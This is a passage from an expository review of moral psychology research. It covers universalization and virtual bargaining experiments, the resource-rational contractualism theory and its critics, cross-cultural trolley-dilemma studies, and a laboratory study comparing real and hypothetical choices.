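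Participants' judgments depended on how many others were interested, which ruled out the last three rows of the table. Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants might be inferring that the community disapproves of the hook when many people want to use it but hold back. They found that judgments also depended on how many hooks the lake could bear, which such an inference would not explain. They found evidence of universalization in children too, and MIT News reports that some were as young as four.

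In a separate experiment, participants rated explanations of why various acts were wrong. In 77% of responses about threshold problems, they agreed that the act was wrong because the outcome would be bad if everyone did the same. In only 32% did they agree that it was wrong because it was unfair, and in 20% because it had harmed someone. But people are not very selective about the first explanation, since participants also endorsed it in 52% of responses about direct harms such as hitting someone.

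The fishing experiments are good evidence that people look beyond what an act will actually cause, but weaker evidence that they judge by agreement. Levine and colleagues point out that versions of the first idea also appear in Kant's ethics and in rule utilitarianism, the theory that people should follow the rules that would have the best results. A rule utilitarian would forbid the hook when 15 people want it, without asking whether anyone would agree to the ban.

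### Outcomes with fairness added

All these findings leave room to doubt that people think about agreement. People may instead weigh good and harm but also care about fairness. How well this explanation works depends on what fairness means.

Defining fairness as equality explains why many people want Hank to give his neighbour half the money. But it does not explain why they think Frank should climb down the well because he has more to lose, or why hardly anyone wants Hank to share his profit with Carol, whose house suffered the same fate as Steve's.

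A richer idea of fairness explains the results better. Suppose people believe that you should pay for damage you cause, share the profit when you use someone else's property, and do more of the work when you gain more from it. These principles would explain the cases of Steve and Carol, the two amounts that people most often suggested for the neighbour, and the case of the men at the well. Fairness can even explain the fishing results. If 15 people want the hook and hold back to protect the lake, John would be taking advantage of their restraint, whereas nobody needs to hold back if only two people want it.

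Le Pargneux and Cushman treat the well example as a case of fairness, but they doubt that people are simply maximizing total welfare. If they were, participants would have to make fairly sophisticated guesses about how much each man would enjoy his gains, and the match between moral judgments and bargaining theory would be a coincidence. In economic games, people's ideas of a fair share also track the power that comes with a player's role, such as making the offer.

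The experiment with the reasonable and unreasonable neighbours is hardest for the sceptic to explain. The house, the paint and the money are the same in both versions, and only the neighbour's willingness to agree differs. The sceptic can reply that a possessive man would be more upset to find his house blue, which is a bad consequence. Researchers could test this reply by describing a neighbour who would refuse on principle but would secretly be pleased with the result. If participants still told Hank to leave the house alone, a rule against acting without consent could explain their answer more easily than fairness or the neighbour's feelings could.

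Theorists of agreement reply that people's ideas of fairness developed because those ideas approximate the results of bargaining. If so, the two explanations may describe the same judgments at different levels. This argument is part of Levine and colleagues' wider theory, which unites all three ways of judging. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that bargaining between self-interested people is not enough, and that models of agreement also need standards of fairness to explain how people judge dealings between unequal parties. People's preference for the worse-off party when dividing a donation supports this objection.

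### Strange cases and ordinary life

Levine and colleagues deliberately made the house-painting story bizarre so that participants would have to work out an answer instead of relying on a ready-made one. Researchers can also change the payment or the damage without changing anything else. But agreement-based judgment should be most useful in unusual cases like this one, which the normal rule was not designed for. The results therefore show that some people can judge this way, but provide little evidence of how often they do.

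The story also leaves out most of what makes real agreements difficult. It involves two people, one sum of money and no future dealings. A manager who breaks an office rule may affect colleagues, clients and shareholders with conflicting interests, and Levine and colleagues doubt that anyone can imagine a full negotiation among so many people. Participants had nothing to gain from Hank's decision, whereas someone in Hank's position might persuade himself that the neighbour had never liked the lawn and would welcome the bleach.

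The stories about bargaining power are more ordinary, but there were only 12, all about men with common American names who had a single chance to cooperate. The largest effect came from a business deal, where people may expect hard bargaining. Le Pargneux and Cushman did not test whether parents, spouses or close friends may use their advantages in the same way.

Participants in the fishing experiments knew exactly how many people wanted the hook and how many hooks would ruin the lake, but someone deciding whether to vote or recycle has no such figures. *How do People Universalize?* points out that even in a queue, predicting what would happen if people stopped respecting the line is extremely complex, because everyone would be planning around everyone else's moves. People who universalize in daily life must therefore simplify a great deal.

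## Which way of judging people use when

People can judge by consequences, by rules or by agreement, and they have to rely on one of these, or some mixture, for each decision. Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman propose a theory of how people do this, called *resource-rational contractualism*. In their view, the ideal way to resolve a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate. That is rarely practical, so people use shortcuts that usually lead to about the same result. "Resource-rational" means making the best use of limited time, information and mental effort, so people should put more effort into a decision only when a better answer is worth it.

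### Shortcuts to an agreement

Levine and colleagues describe two ways to save effort. Instead of having the conversation, people can imagine how it would go or remember what people agreed in similar cases. They can also settle many cases at once by agreeing on a rule or on how much each person's welfare should count. The table combines the two, mostly with examples from Levine and colleagues.

| What people settle | By negotiating | By imagining a negotiation | By recalling past agreements |
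|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Two colleagues discuss who should get an empty office | A hungry woman asks herself whether her co-worker would mind her taking a granola bar | A student who was late on Monday without penalty expects the same on Tuesday |
| How much each person's welfare counts | An employee complains that her boss undervalues her | A man considers whether his friend would feel neglected if he refused a favour | Parents who already count their children's wishes equally work out how to slice a cake |
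| A rule for a kind of act | Fishermen agree on limits to protect a fishery | Someone asks what would happen if everyone littered | A swimmer follows the rules she knows from another pool |

The parents slicing the cake are judging by consequences. They compare how much each child would enjoy each piece, without reconsidering whether the children's wishes should count equally. The swimmer is judging by a rule, which takes even less thought because she doesn't have to consider anyone's welfare. Levine and colleagues think both are relying on earlier agreements, real or imagined, that other people may have made.

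The theory can also explain why someone weighs the same person's welfare differently in different places. A kindergarten teacher makes sacrifices for a needy pupil during the school day and gives little thought to his own elderly parents. When he visits his parents over the holidays, he does the reverse. A utilitarian would find this hard to justify, because the pupil's welfare matters just as much during the holidays. Levine and colleagues argue that the teacher agreed to look after the pupil only at school. In the scoring model, this one agreement explains why he gives the pupil's welfare more weight at school than elsewhere.

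### When extra effort pays

Levine and colleagues state their predictions in words, but some simple arithmetic shows where the predictions come from. Suppose a person can follow a rule or imagine a negotiation, and either method might miss the outcome that everyone would have agreed to. Imagining the negotiation is worthwhile when

cost of a mistake × (accuracy of imagining − accuracy of the rule) > extra effort.

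In a familiar situation, following a rule might give the right answer 90% of the time, and imagining what the others want might give it 95% of the time. If imagining takes 2 more units of effort, it is worthwhile only when a mistake would be worse than spending 40 units of effort. In a new situation, the rule might be right only half the time. Imagining would also be less reliable, because it is harder to guess what people want. But if it were still right 80% of the time, it would be worthwhile whenever a mistake would be worse than spending about 7 units. People should therefore follow rules in familiar cases with little at stake, and imagine what the others want when a case is new or serious. If they can't guess, they may have to ask.

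Rules also take effort to establish, so they suit situations that recur. Suppose a rule saves 2 units of effort each time but makes outcomes worse by an average of 0.5 units. If agreeing on it took 15 units, the net savings would make up for that effort after ten uses. Parents might reasonably agree on a rule for who collects the children from gymnastics every Wednesday. Friends and spouses also face many questions they could not have planned for, such as whether one of them should cross town on a busy day to pick up the other's dry cleaning. Levine and colleagues expect people to answer these by relying on a general sense of how much each person's interests count. Strangers with a single unusual problem have little reason to develop either a rule or this general sense.

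A less flattering prediction is that people switch frameworks when it benefits them. If two colleagues want the same office and the usual rule favours seniority, the junior one has a reason to question the rule, especially if she would do well in a negotiation. It would be rational for her to propose bargaining instead, but the senior colleague would probably doubt that she was acting on principle.

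These predictions are about how people think, not what they conclude. The theory is therefore compatible with most people refusing to push the man off the footbridge, even with five lives at stake. Someone might think hard about the case and conclude that the man would never agree to be pushed. High stakes can also be a reason to keep a rule. Levine and colleagues point out that rules help people coordinate, as when everyone drives on the same side of the road. A driver who reconsidered which side to drive on whenever lives were at risk would cause accidents.

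### Tests with higher stakes

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes with 200 participants, 50 in each of four groups. Two groups read about a doctor at an urgent care clinic with ten patients in line. The patients had mild to moderate symptoms in the low-stakes version and moderate to severe symptoms in the high-stakes version. The first patient in line was never the sickest, so "first come, first served" conflicted with treating the sickest patient first.

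The other two groups read a variation on the house-painting story, in which a stranger offers Hank either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule and how acceptable it would be to break it. The table gives the average ratings, with effect sizes calculated from the test statistics.

| Act | Low stakes | High stakes | Effect size (*d*) |
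|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treats the first person in line | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| The doctor treats someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 | 0.75 |
| Hank turns the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 | 0.33 |
| Hank accepts the offer | 4.4 | 5.3 | 0.57 |

All four differences were in the predicted direction. The evidence that approval for turning the stranger away changed is weak, because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.04), which ignores the possibility of a change in the opposite direction. Higher stakes reversed the ranking of the doctor's two options, but even with $5 million on offer, participants found it more acceptable for Hank to refuse than to accept.

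The doctor's case does not show that anyone changed frameworks. Wu and colleagues kept the same relative difference in severity between the first patient and the sickest one in both versions. But someone with a sore throat who has to wait may be uncomfortable for an hour, while someone with seizures may die. A person who always gave the same weight to welfare and to the rule could therefore follow the order of the line in the sore throat version and depart from it in the seizure version. *Threshold deontology*, the view that people should follow moral rules until the consequences become bad enough, predicts the same change without referring to mental effort.

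The most informative result is how much participants thought Hank should pay his neighbours if he accepted. When the offer was $5 million, many answers clustered around half the total, as virtual bargaining predicts. When it was $50,000, answers were more spread out and leaned towards small sums that would cover the damage. The lower offer still came to $5,000 a door, well above what owners typically ask, so people who imagined a bargain in both cases should have favoured a roughly even split each time. This is some evidence that the higher offer changed how participants thought. But half of $5 million would still make Hank rich, so some participants may simply have felt that he could afford to be generous.

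Because different people read the low-stakes and high-stakes versions, Wu and colleagues could not tell who would have switched. Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, used a probabilistic model to infer how each participant judged a case. Participants could either apply a standard rule or imagine what two people would agree to, which is called virtual bargaining. About a third followed the rule when the stakes were low and switched to virtual bargaining when they were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always used virtual bargaining. A model in which people switched in the opposite direction did not fit the data.

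Even in an experiment designed around the theory, only about a third of people switched as it predicts. Group averages could easily hide this. Suppose people approve of breaking a rule 20% of the time when they judge by the rule and 80% of the time when they bargain. If a third always judge by the rule, a third always bargain, and a third switch from the rule to bargaining as the stakes rise, average approval would rise from 40% at low stakes to 60% at high stakes, which might look like a modest change in everyone.

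Levine and colleagues could explain the people who never switch by supposing that imagining a negotiation is easy for some people and hard for others. Researchers would need to measure that effort separately to test this, because otherwise the theory could fit any mixture of the three groups. The reversed model is also a weak comparison, because even someone whose weights never change would break the rule more readily at higher stakes.

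A better way to test the role of effort is to make thinking harder while keeping the stakes the same. An earlier triage study with the same title, by Wu, Ren and Levine, varied both the number of patients and the severity of their symptoms. People were more likely to follow the rule when there were more patients to compare, as the theory predicts. But treating someone out of turn in a longer line can also mean making more people wait, which is a reason not to do it even for someone who finds the comparison easy.

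If people use rules to save effort, they should rely on them more when they are hurried or distracted. Wu and colleagues recommend testing this with time limits. In the 68 studies that Rehren combined, however, the average effect of hurry and distraction was close to zero. Most of those studies used sacrificial dilemmas, in which comparing one death with five takes almost no effort. Hurry might matter more when someone has to compare ten patients or guess what a neighbour would accept.

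### Exceptions to the queue

At a deli, a customer can usually skip the line to get a glass of tap water but not to buy a soda, even if both would delay the line equally. Awad and colleagues use this example to show that people do more than estimate the delay. In their view, people usually apply the rule about waiting quickly and without much thought, and think more slowly when they suspect an exception. This slower thinking can be about outcomes, as in most versions of dual-process theory, or about what everyone could accept.

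Levine and colleagues add that people can work out what a rule is for by asking why anyone would have agreed to it. They imagine a visitor to a village where everyone can take unlimited water from a nearby well but only one bucket a week from a distant well. Pregnant or sick villagers can take a bucket from the distant well every day. The visitor can infer that the distant water is scarce and valuable, and perhaps cleaner. She could then make a sensible guess about a case nobody has mentioned, such as whether a mother can take extra water for a feverish baby. Levine and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether people make such inferences.

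A coffee line, they suggest, exists to share out the coffee and the waiting fairly. A customer who got the wrong drink can go back to the front because he has already waited, but a customer who is merely in a hurry wants to skip the wait. The traveller whose flight leaves in 20 minutes has not waited either, so this purpose cannot explain why anyone would let her through.

In Awad and colleagues' study, the universalization rating tracked verdicts more closely than did participants' estimates of how long each person would delay the line, how much that person would gain and how much everyone else would lose. Levine and colleagues also cite studies by Kwon and colleagues in which many people's judgments fit universalization without prompting.

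These findings support the idea that people make exceptions for reasons others could accept, but they do not show that people switch from a quick, easy method to a slow, effortful one. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need more evidence that universalization is slow and effortful. White and colleagues predicted average verdicts about the classroom snack line very accurately with one set of weights for every story, so people could be making the same calculation in easy and difficult cases.

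### Is agreement the aim?

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the theory along with a reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*. In the reply, Levine and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limitations, and they revise it in response. In their original article, they had anticipated several of the objections.

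One objection is that people might be saving effort in pursuit of some goal other than agreement. Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that resource-rationality can be combined in the same way with other moral theories, such as global consequentialism, which judges rules and motives as well as acts by their consequences. A global consequentialist could follow a rule against stealing because it usually does good and saves thought, but calculate the consequences when a lot is at stake. She would switch methods in much the same situations as someone seeking an agreement, so experiments that only raise the stakes cannot show which aim people have.

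Levine and colleagues argue in the original article that everyday rules fit agreement better than total welfare. Someone who wanted only the greatest total welfare would break a promise whenever other people gained more than the promisee lost. Most of us think we need the promisee's permission to break a promise, or at least good reason to believe she would give it. Property rights are similar, since taking things from one person and giving them to another would sometimes increase total welfare.

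This argument works against someone who calculates the consequences of each act, but a consequentialist can also value promises and property because people need to rely on them. In the experiment about Hank, people's advice to him depended on whether his neighbour was reasonable. This is better evidence that people judge by agreement, because the experiment varied what the neighbour would accept.

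Lloyd thinks the theory leaves out more of ordinary morality than Levine and colleagues admit, including judgments about animals and future generations. Animals cannot negotiate, and people born in 2150 can offer nothing to anyone alive today. Levine and colleagues concede that agreement cannot explain the duty to care for one's own children, which they attribute to evolution, or the condemnation of acts that harm nobody, such as eating certain foods.

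People may care about those who cannot bargain for several reasons. They may extend a habit beyond the cases it was meant for, as when a shopkeeper is as polite to a passing tourist as to his regular customers. Kindness to the powerless may also earn someone a good reputation among people who can return favours. Or people may imagine what parties would agree to if none of them knew what position they would occupy.

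If concern for animals is just an overextended habit, as the comparison with the shopkeeper suggests, people who think carefully about who can take part in an agreement should come to care less about animals. If their concern stays the same or grows, the habit explanation is probably wrong. An agreement between parties who don't know their positions could cover future generations more easily, but only if the people imagining it already think future generations should be included.

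### What else affects the choice

Kardos argues in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) that mental capacity alone does not determine which method people use. People also have preferences among ways of judging, and learned responses can keep influencing them even when they are able to think a case through. The participants in Trujillo and colleagues' experiment who followed the rule at every level of stakes might be an example. Levine and colleagues also expect novelty, stakes and self-interest to matter, so they can reply that they never relied on capacity alone. But they expect these factors to work by changing what someone gains from extra thought. A person who keeps to a rule because it is part of her religion, or because she wants others to trust her, may not be weighing that gain at all.

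Imagining a negotiation may also be less accurate than Levine and colleagues suppose. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) reviews research showing that negotiators overestimate the strength of their arguments, the fairness of their positions and how far others will agree with them. Some of these misunderstandings persist even after they negotiate. This could reverse the prediction about stakes. In the earlier arithmetic, if bias reduced the accuracy of an imagined negotiation from 95% to 85%, the 90% accurate rule would be better however much was at stake. The junior colleague who wants the office might have reason to distrust her feeling that everyone would agree to give it to her.

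Levine and colleagues recognize that people question rules when they expect to gain, but Mullen and Bauman want the theory to explain how such biases systematically distort the result. Mullen and Bauman add that when a fair procedure produces an outcome, people often accept it even if they would otherwise reject it. Levine and colleagues discuss something similar in courts, where people agree to treat a defendant as innocent or guilty whatever they privately believe.

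Both sides of another dispute use the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence. Levine and colleagues describe how people began with broad rules, such as isolating completely, then worked out exceptions for small groups of friends, walking outdoors without a mask or sipping water on a plane. They regard this as renegotiation in a changed world. In *Moral flexibility without mutual benefits*, Fu and Mei argue that the changes led to persistent disagreement, because group loyalties, emotional reactions and a tendency to favour confirming evidence kept people from agreeing. Levine and colleagues allow for conflicting interests and failed negotiations. But if people revise their rules without getting any closer to agreement, the search for mutual benefit is at best a partial explanation.

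### Unjust bargains and unreliable partners

A worker with no better option may accept very low pay in terrible conditions. The deal leaves both him and his employer better off, so it passes a simple test of agreement. Yet many people would say that the employer is exploiting him, even though he agreed. Mullen and Bauman object that a full theory of moral judgment must also explain how people decide whether the existing distribution of wealth and power is just.

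Levine and colleagues raise this case themselves and treat it as a limit of bargaining theory. They note that many people are also drawn to the opposite view, that a deal is acceptable if everyone consents. They suggest that equal rights might come from a wider agreement about rules for the whole society. Someone who could turn out to be either the worker or the employer would have reason to support a minimum wage. This reasoning is closer to Rawls's contractualism than to Hobbes's, and it gives a different answer from a bargain between the two people involved. Predicting which answer people will give requires knowing when they imagine the wider agreement, and the goal of saving effort doesn't seem to determine that.

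In *The third axis*, Kuhlmeier and Dunfield accept much of the theory but argue that it starts too late, because people need to identify reliable partners before they can make an effective agreement. Agreeing to divide profits fairly, for example, is little use if one partner will disappear with the money. Levine and colleagues already discuss reputation and suggest that people negotiate over which traits make a good partner, such as loyalty to friends or generosity to everyone, but they leave the details to future research.

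People can also save effort by letting somebody else decide. Radkani and Saxe, in *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, propose adding this to the theory. For instance, a patient in the urgent care clinic might accept the nurse's decision about who goes first without imagining what everyone in the waiting room would agree to. *Institutions as cached computation for resource-rational negotiation* similarly proposes that institutions store agreements so that people don't have to negotiate them again. These agreements can become rigid, which gives people a reason to reopen them. If these proposals are right, some differences in how people judge will depend more on which authorities they trust than on how hard they think.

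## Studies across countries and cultures

Many participants in these experiments were American, and people elsewhere might judge differently. They might respond to different features of a case, so that pushing someone seems worse than pulling a lever in one country but not in another. Or they might respond to the same features but approve of sacrifices more or less often.

In the scoring model, people can agree about the features and still reach different verdicts. Suppose that diverting the trolley and pushing the man are again breaches of size 2 and size 6. If people in one country give rules a weight of 0.5, diverting scores 3 and pushing scores 1, so they approve of both. If people in another country give rules a weight of 2, the scores are 0 and −8, so they approve of neither. People in both countries still consider pushing worse than diverting.

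### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The largest comparison uses data from Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Visitors could also judge the switch, loop and footbridge cases, which were illustrated and available in ten languages. For each case, they chose which of two actions a man in blue should take. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people. They included only countries where at least 200 people had judged all three cases.

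In every country, people favoured the sacrifice most often in the switch case (81% on average across countries), less often in the loop case (72%) and least often in the footbridge case (51%). Because the same people judged all three cases, at least 30% of participants in a typical country must have favoured diverting the trolley but not pushing the man.

The gap between the switch and loop cases was small and looked similar in all the countries with large samples. The gap between the loop and footbridge cases was about twice as large and varied more. Chance variation should have shrunk in the larger samples, but this variation grew. So although people everywhere objected most to the push in the footbridge case, culture seems to affect how much more they objected to it.

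Like earlier researchers, Awad and colleagues found less approval of sacrifice in China and Japan than in the United States. But Americans were among the Western participants most likely to favour a sacrifice, and Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least likely in Asia. Comparing only these countries therefore exaggerates the difference between East and West.

To explain the variation, Awad and colleagues looked at *relational mobility*, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships, in the 23 countries for which they had estimates. Where relational mobility was higher, people favoured more sacrifices, with correlations of 0.67 for the switch case, 0.56 for the loop case and 0.64 for the footbridge case. These links remained after the researchers accounted for individualism, national income and religiosity.

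Awad and colleagues' explanation is that people who endorse sacrifices seem less trustworthy. Someone who can't easily replace her friends has more to lose by seeming untrustworthy, so she may keep such opinions to herself or come to find them unthinkable. If so, some of the refusals that researchers call "deontological" come from concern about reputation, or from a social pressure that began with it. But the opposite result would also have been easy to explain because, as they point out, people who have to compete for new friends might be especially careful to seem trustworthy. Previous studies had also shown the loss of trust only in Western countries, where relational mobility is high.

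Asian countries account for most of the pattern. Among them, the correlation for the switch case was 0.95, but the reported statistics imply that it comes from just six countries. Any other variable that ranks those six in roughly the same order would explain their answers equally well.

The website's visitors were not typical of their countries either. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. This may help explain why 51% favoured pushing the man, compared with 12% who called it permissible in Hauser and colleagues' web study. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that approval of such sacrifices has risen over the past few decades. The unusual sample is a bigger problem for the differences between countries than for the order of the cases, which was the same in all 42. If the site attracted students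 in one country and a broader public in another, some of the apparent cultural differences would reflect who visited.

In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) looked more directly at what people think others will approve of. They asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in the switch and footbridge cases, and how many people out of 100 would find acting morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the man. It made no difference to either group whether the train would kill people or only injure them. But the Chinese participants were less willing than the English participants to flip the switch, and their willingness to act fell further below the approval they expected from others.

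Jiang and Harvey conclude that the Chinese participants were more influenced by what other people would think. The larger gap is odd evidence for this, because people who follow others' opinions should give answers close to what they think those opinions are. The Chinese participants may instead have been more reluctant to take responsibility for a death, like the Japanese students who became less willing to pull the lever after more thought.

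### Personal force and intention in 45 countries

The three cases on the Moral Machine site differ in more than one way, so they cannot show which features matter everywhere. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments on personal force and intention, here meaning harming someone as a means rather than as a side effect. They preregistered their predictions and analyses, and 140 laboratories in 45 countries then collected answers from 27,502 people. Each participant read a trolley story and a speedboat story with the same structure and rated the act in each from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

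The researchers grouped the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, using an earlier classification based on people's moral preferences. The table shows their main results for the trolley stories. A *Bayes factor* compares how well two hypotheses fit the data. Here, one hypothesis is that combining force and intention lowers ratings further, and the other is that it does not. Bago and colleagues treated a value above 10 as strong evidence of an effect, below 0.1 as strong evidence of no effect, and anything in between as inconclusive.

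| Trolley stories | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in rating when the agent uses personal force | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| Drop in rating when the harm is a means | 0.99 | 1.47 | 1.46 |
| Extra drop when force and means are combined | −0.11 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Bayes factor for the extra drop | 0.6 | 9.4 | 150 billion |

Force and intention each lowered ratings in all three clusters, and did so in the speedboat stories too. This is the best evidence that the same features influence judgment in many countries. The study compared pushing the man with a pole to dropping him with a switch, so the result also supports Greene and colleagues' view that people object to force and not just to touch.

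The extra drop from combining force and intention was clear only in the West, though people in the East may also react this way. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 people in each cluster, but after exclusions they had only 323 in the East and 690 in the South. When they analysed everyone's answers, they found strong evidence of the extra drop for the trolley stories in the East as well. For the speedboat stories, they found it only in the West, with or without exclusions.

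The uncertainty matters because the extra drop suggested that Greene and colleagues' American participants might be following a single rule. If people in some countries object to force and to using someone as a means, but do not object more strongly when the two are combined, they may have two separate objections rather than a single rule.

Bago and colleagues also predicted that the combination would matter more in collectivist countries, where people emphasise their groups more and, according to some research, feel guilt and shame more often and more intensely. The Bayes factors were 1.2 for the trolley stories and 0.9 for the speedboat stories, so the data favoured neither this prediction nor its opposite. An unplanned analysis of all participants gave moderate support to the prediction in the speedboat stories (Bayes factor 5.1). The researchers found no evidence that people in collectivist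 countries approved of fewer sacrifices overall.

The planned analyses excluded 81% of participants, mostly because they already knew about such dilemmas, failed an attention check or found the material confusing. Over half of all participants were familiar with such dilemmas, and excluding them might have removed many of the more educated people. However, the separate effects of force and intention remained when Bago and colleagues included everyone.

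### Accidents, motives and excuses

Societies differ more in how they judge accidental harm than in how they judge trolley stories, where the person who acts knows that someone will die. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies for *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*. Eight were small-scale societies that lived by hunting and gathering, herding or small-scale farming, such as the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

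Participants heard stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a village well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. The person acted on purpose in some versions and by accident in others. Other versions did not mention intention but gave the person a motive to do it or a reason not to. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward it deserved and what it would do to the person's reputation.

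Across all ten societies, an intention or a motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba or on Yasawa. Among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans, an intention or a motive made little or no difference even when someone had poisoned the well. Barrett and colleagues mention that some Pacific societies discourage speculation about other people's reasons, which might help explain the result on Yasawa. However, the researchers could have missed a modest effect, because each society had only about 32 participants and each participant heard four of the 16 versions, so about eight people per society heard any one version.

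Intentions and motives multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by 20 for theft but by only about 1.5 for breaking a food taboo. Theft was also the offence for which societies differed most in how much intentions counted.

Other stories tested possible excuses for hitting someone. People in every society were more lenient if the man was defending himself or had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. People on Yasawa therefore considered some reasons for acting, even though they made little distinction between deliberate and accidental harm. People in Los Angeles were also much more lenient if the man was insane or mistakenly believed he was breaking up a real fight, but people on Yasawa were not. No society was lenient with a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy.

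Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in all societies consider reasons for acting in some situations, though the reasons and situations vary. The fire story is also a small example of people in all ten societies setting aside a rule against violence. They might excuse the blow because a fire is worse than a bruise, because their rule has an exception for emergencies, or because the person who was hit would also want the fire put out. The ratings cannot show which of these ways of judging they used.

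### Trolley cases outside industrial societies

Nearly all the participants in the two large trolley studies could use a computer and read a national language. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) object to generalizing from such samples and describe their research in a village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. Besides the trolley cases, they used two stories about a cattle stampede heading for five men. In one, a man can push a gate closed to send the cattle towards one person instead. In the other, he can stop the cattle by pushing a man off a fence into their path.

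The villagers accepted sacrifices more often than people in previous studies had, and they did not judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful failures to act. Winking and Koster cite a study of a Maya community in Mexico that also found no difference between the two, although the Maya participants did object more to harm that involved contact and used someone as a means. People in close-knit communities may judge the two alike because they imagine the characters as people they know. In an earlier experiment, participants judged actions more harshly than failures to act among strangers but not among friends. The difference between acting and failing to act, which affected ratings in Cushman and colleagues' web study, may therefore be less universal than the objection to pushing someone.

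A refusal can also mean something different in another society. The Yali of Papua, Indonesia, rarely chose to sacrifice one man to save five, and Gawronski and Ng note that they were less willing to do so than Canadians. According to Winking and Koster, the researchers who studied the Yali think this was largely because participants expected the dead man's relatives to take revenge. Someone who refuses for this reason is thinking about consequences, but a standard analysis would count the refusal as deontological. Baron and Goodwin raised this kind of disagreement about consequences as an objection to the CNI model.

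Careful translation does not remove this difficulty. In Bago and colleagues' study, one group translated the material, another translated it back, and the translators discussed any discrepancies. Two local non-academics then checked whether the text made sense. Only native speakers could take part, because people sometimes judge dilemmas differently in a foreign language. Even so, 19% of participants in the Eastern cluster and 12% in the Southern cluster found the material confusing, compared with 9% in the Western cluster. Bago and colleagues suspect the speedboat stories, written for Americans, were hard for some people to follow. If so, confusion may have hidden a real effect of combining force and intention.

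Pictures and familiar settings like the cattle stampede can make a story easier to understand. But researchers can't know what an answer means unless they also ask people what they think would happen next.

### Universalization and agreement

There is very little cross-cultural evidence on agreement-based judgment. The main exception is *How universal is universalization?*, a preprint about an experiment with 2,652 people in 20 countries. Participants judged rule-breaking in a video game designed to work without language, which avoids many translation problems. Universalization played an important part in judgments in all 20 countries, though its influence varied in strength. Earlier evidence that people universalize when judging rule-breaking came only from English speakers in the United States.

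This is one study, with an average of about 130 people per country. It has the same limitation as the fishing experiments, since people can universalize without thinking about agreement.

There seems to be no comparable cross-cultural study of virtual bargaining. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) compares two ways of combining people's preferences, the Nash product and the utilitarian sum, but all its participants were American adults, as were those in Le Pargneux and Cushman's experiments on bargaining power.

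People in different societies may well expect different bargains. Awad and colleagues cite research with economic games in which ideas of fair behaviour varied across cultures. Winking and Koster report that people in the Nicaraguan village usually pay for help with private work, sometimes even when the helper is a brother. One man had to pay his brother to help bury a cow that a snake had killed. Villagers who heard about the two men at the well might therefore expect the owner of the wedding ring to pay the other man to climb down.

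If people in another country gave different answers from Americans, they could still be judging by what people would agree to, because the two groups would be imagining different deals. To test this, researchers would first have to find out what people in each place would accept, as Levine and colleagues did for damage to a neighbour's house. They could then check whether moral judgments in each place matched what people there would accept.

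## Real decisions and everyday dilemmas

Apart from a few games with real payments, the studies described so far asked people about invented events, so their answers harmed no one. A person who says she would never push the man off the footbridge has not had to watch the trolley hit five people. If people judge differently when the harm is real, their shifts between written dilemmas may not predict their behavior well.

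### One mouse or five

For *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) brought 192 students in Belgium, one at a time, into a laboratory with an electroshock machine and two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never actually delivered a shock. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

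In the laboratory, 84% of students pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined the situation. This is hard to reconcile with Greene's original dual-process theory, because seeing live animals about to suffer should have aroused more emotion and led more students to refuse. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people misjudge what they would do in unfamiliar situations, or give written answers that make them look good. But the students in the laboratory may also have found the button easier to press because they suspected that the machine was harmless. When the researchers later asked how sure they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%. These doubts probably don't explain the whole difference, since most students felt very uncomfortable and excluding the few who had been certain didn't change the results.

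The students had also rated the "greater good" option in ten standard dilemmas. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among students who imagined the mice, but by only 1.35 among those who faced real mice. The second figure was not statistically significant, and Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas do not predict real behaviour.

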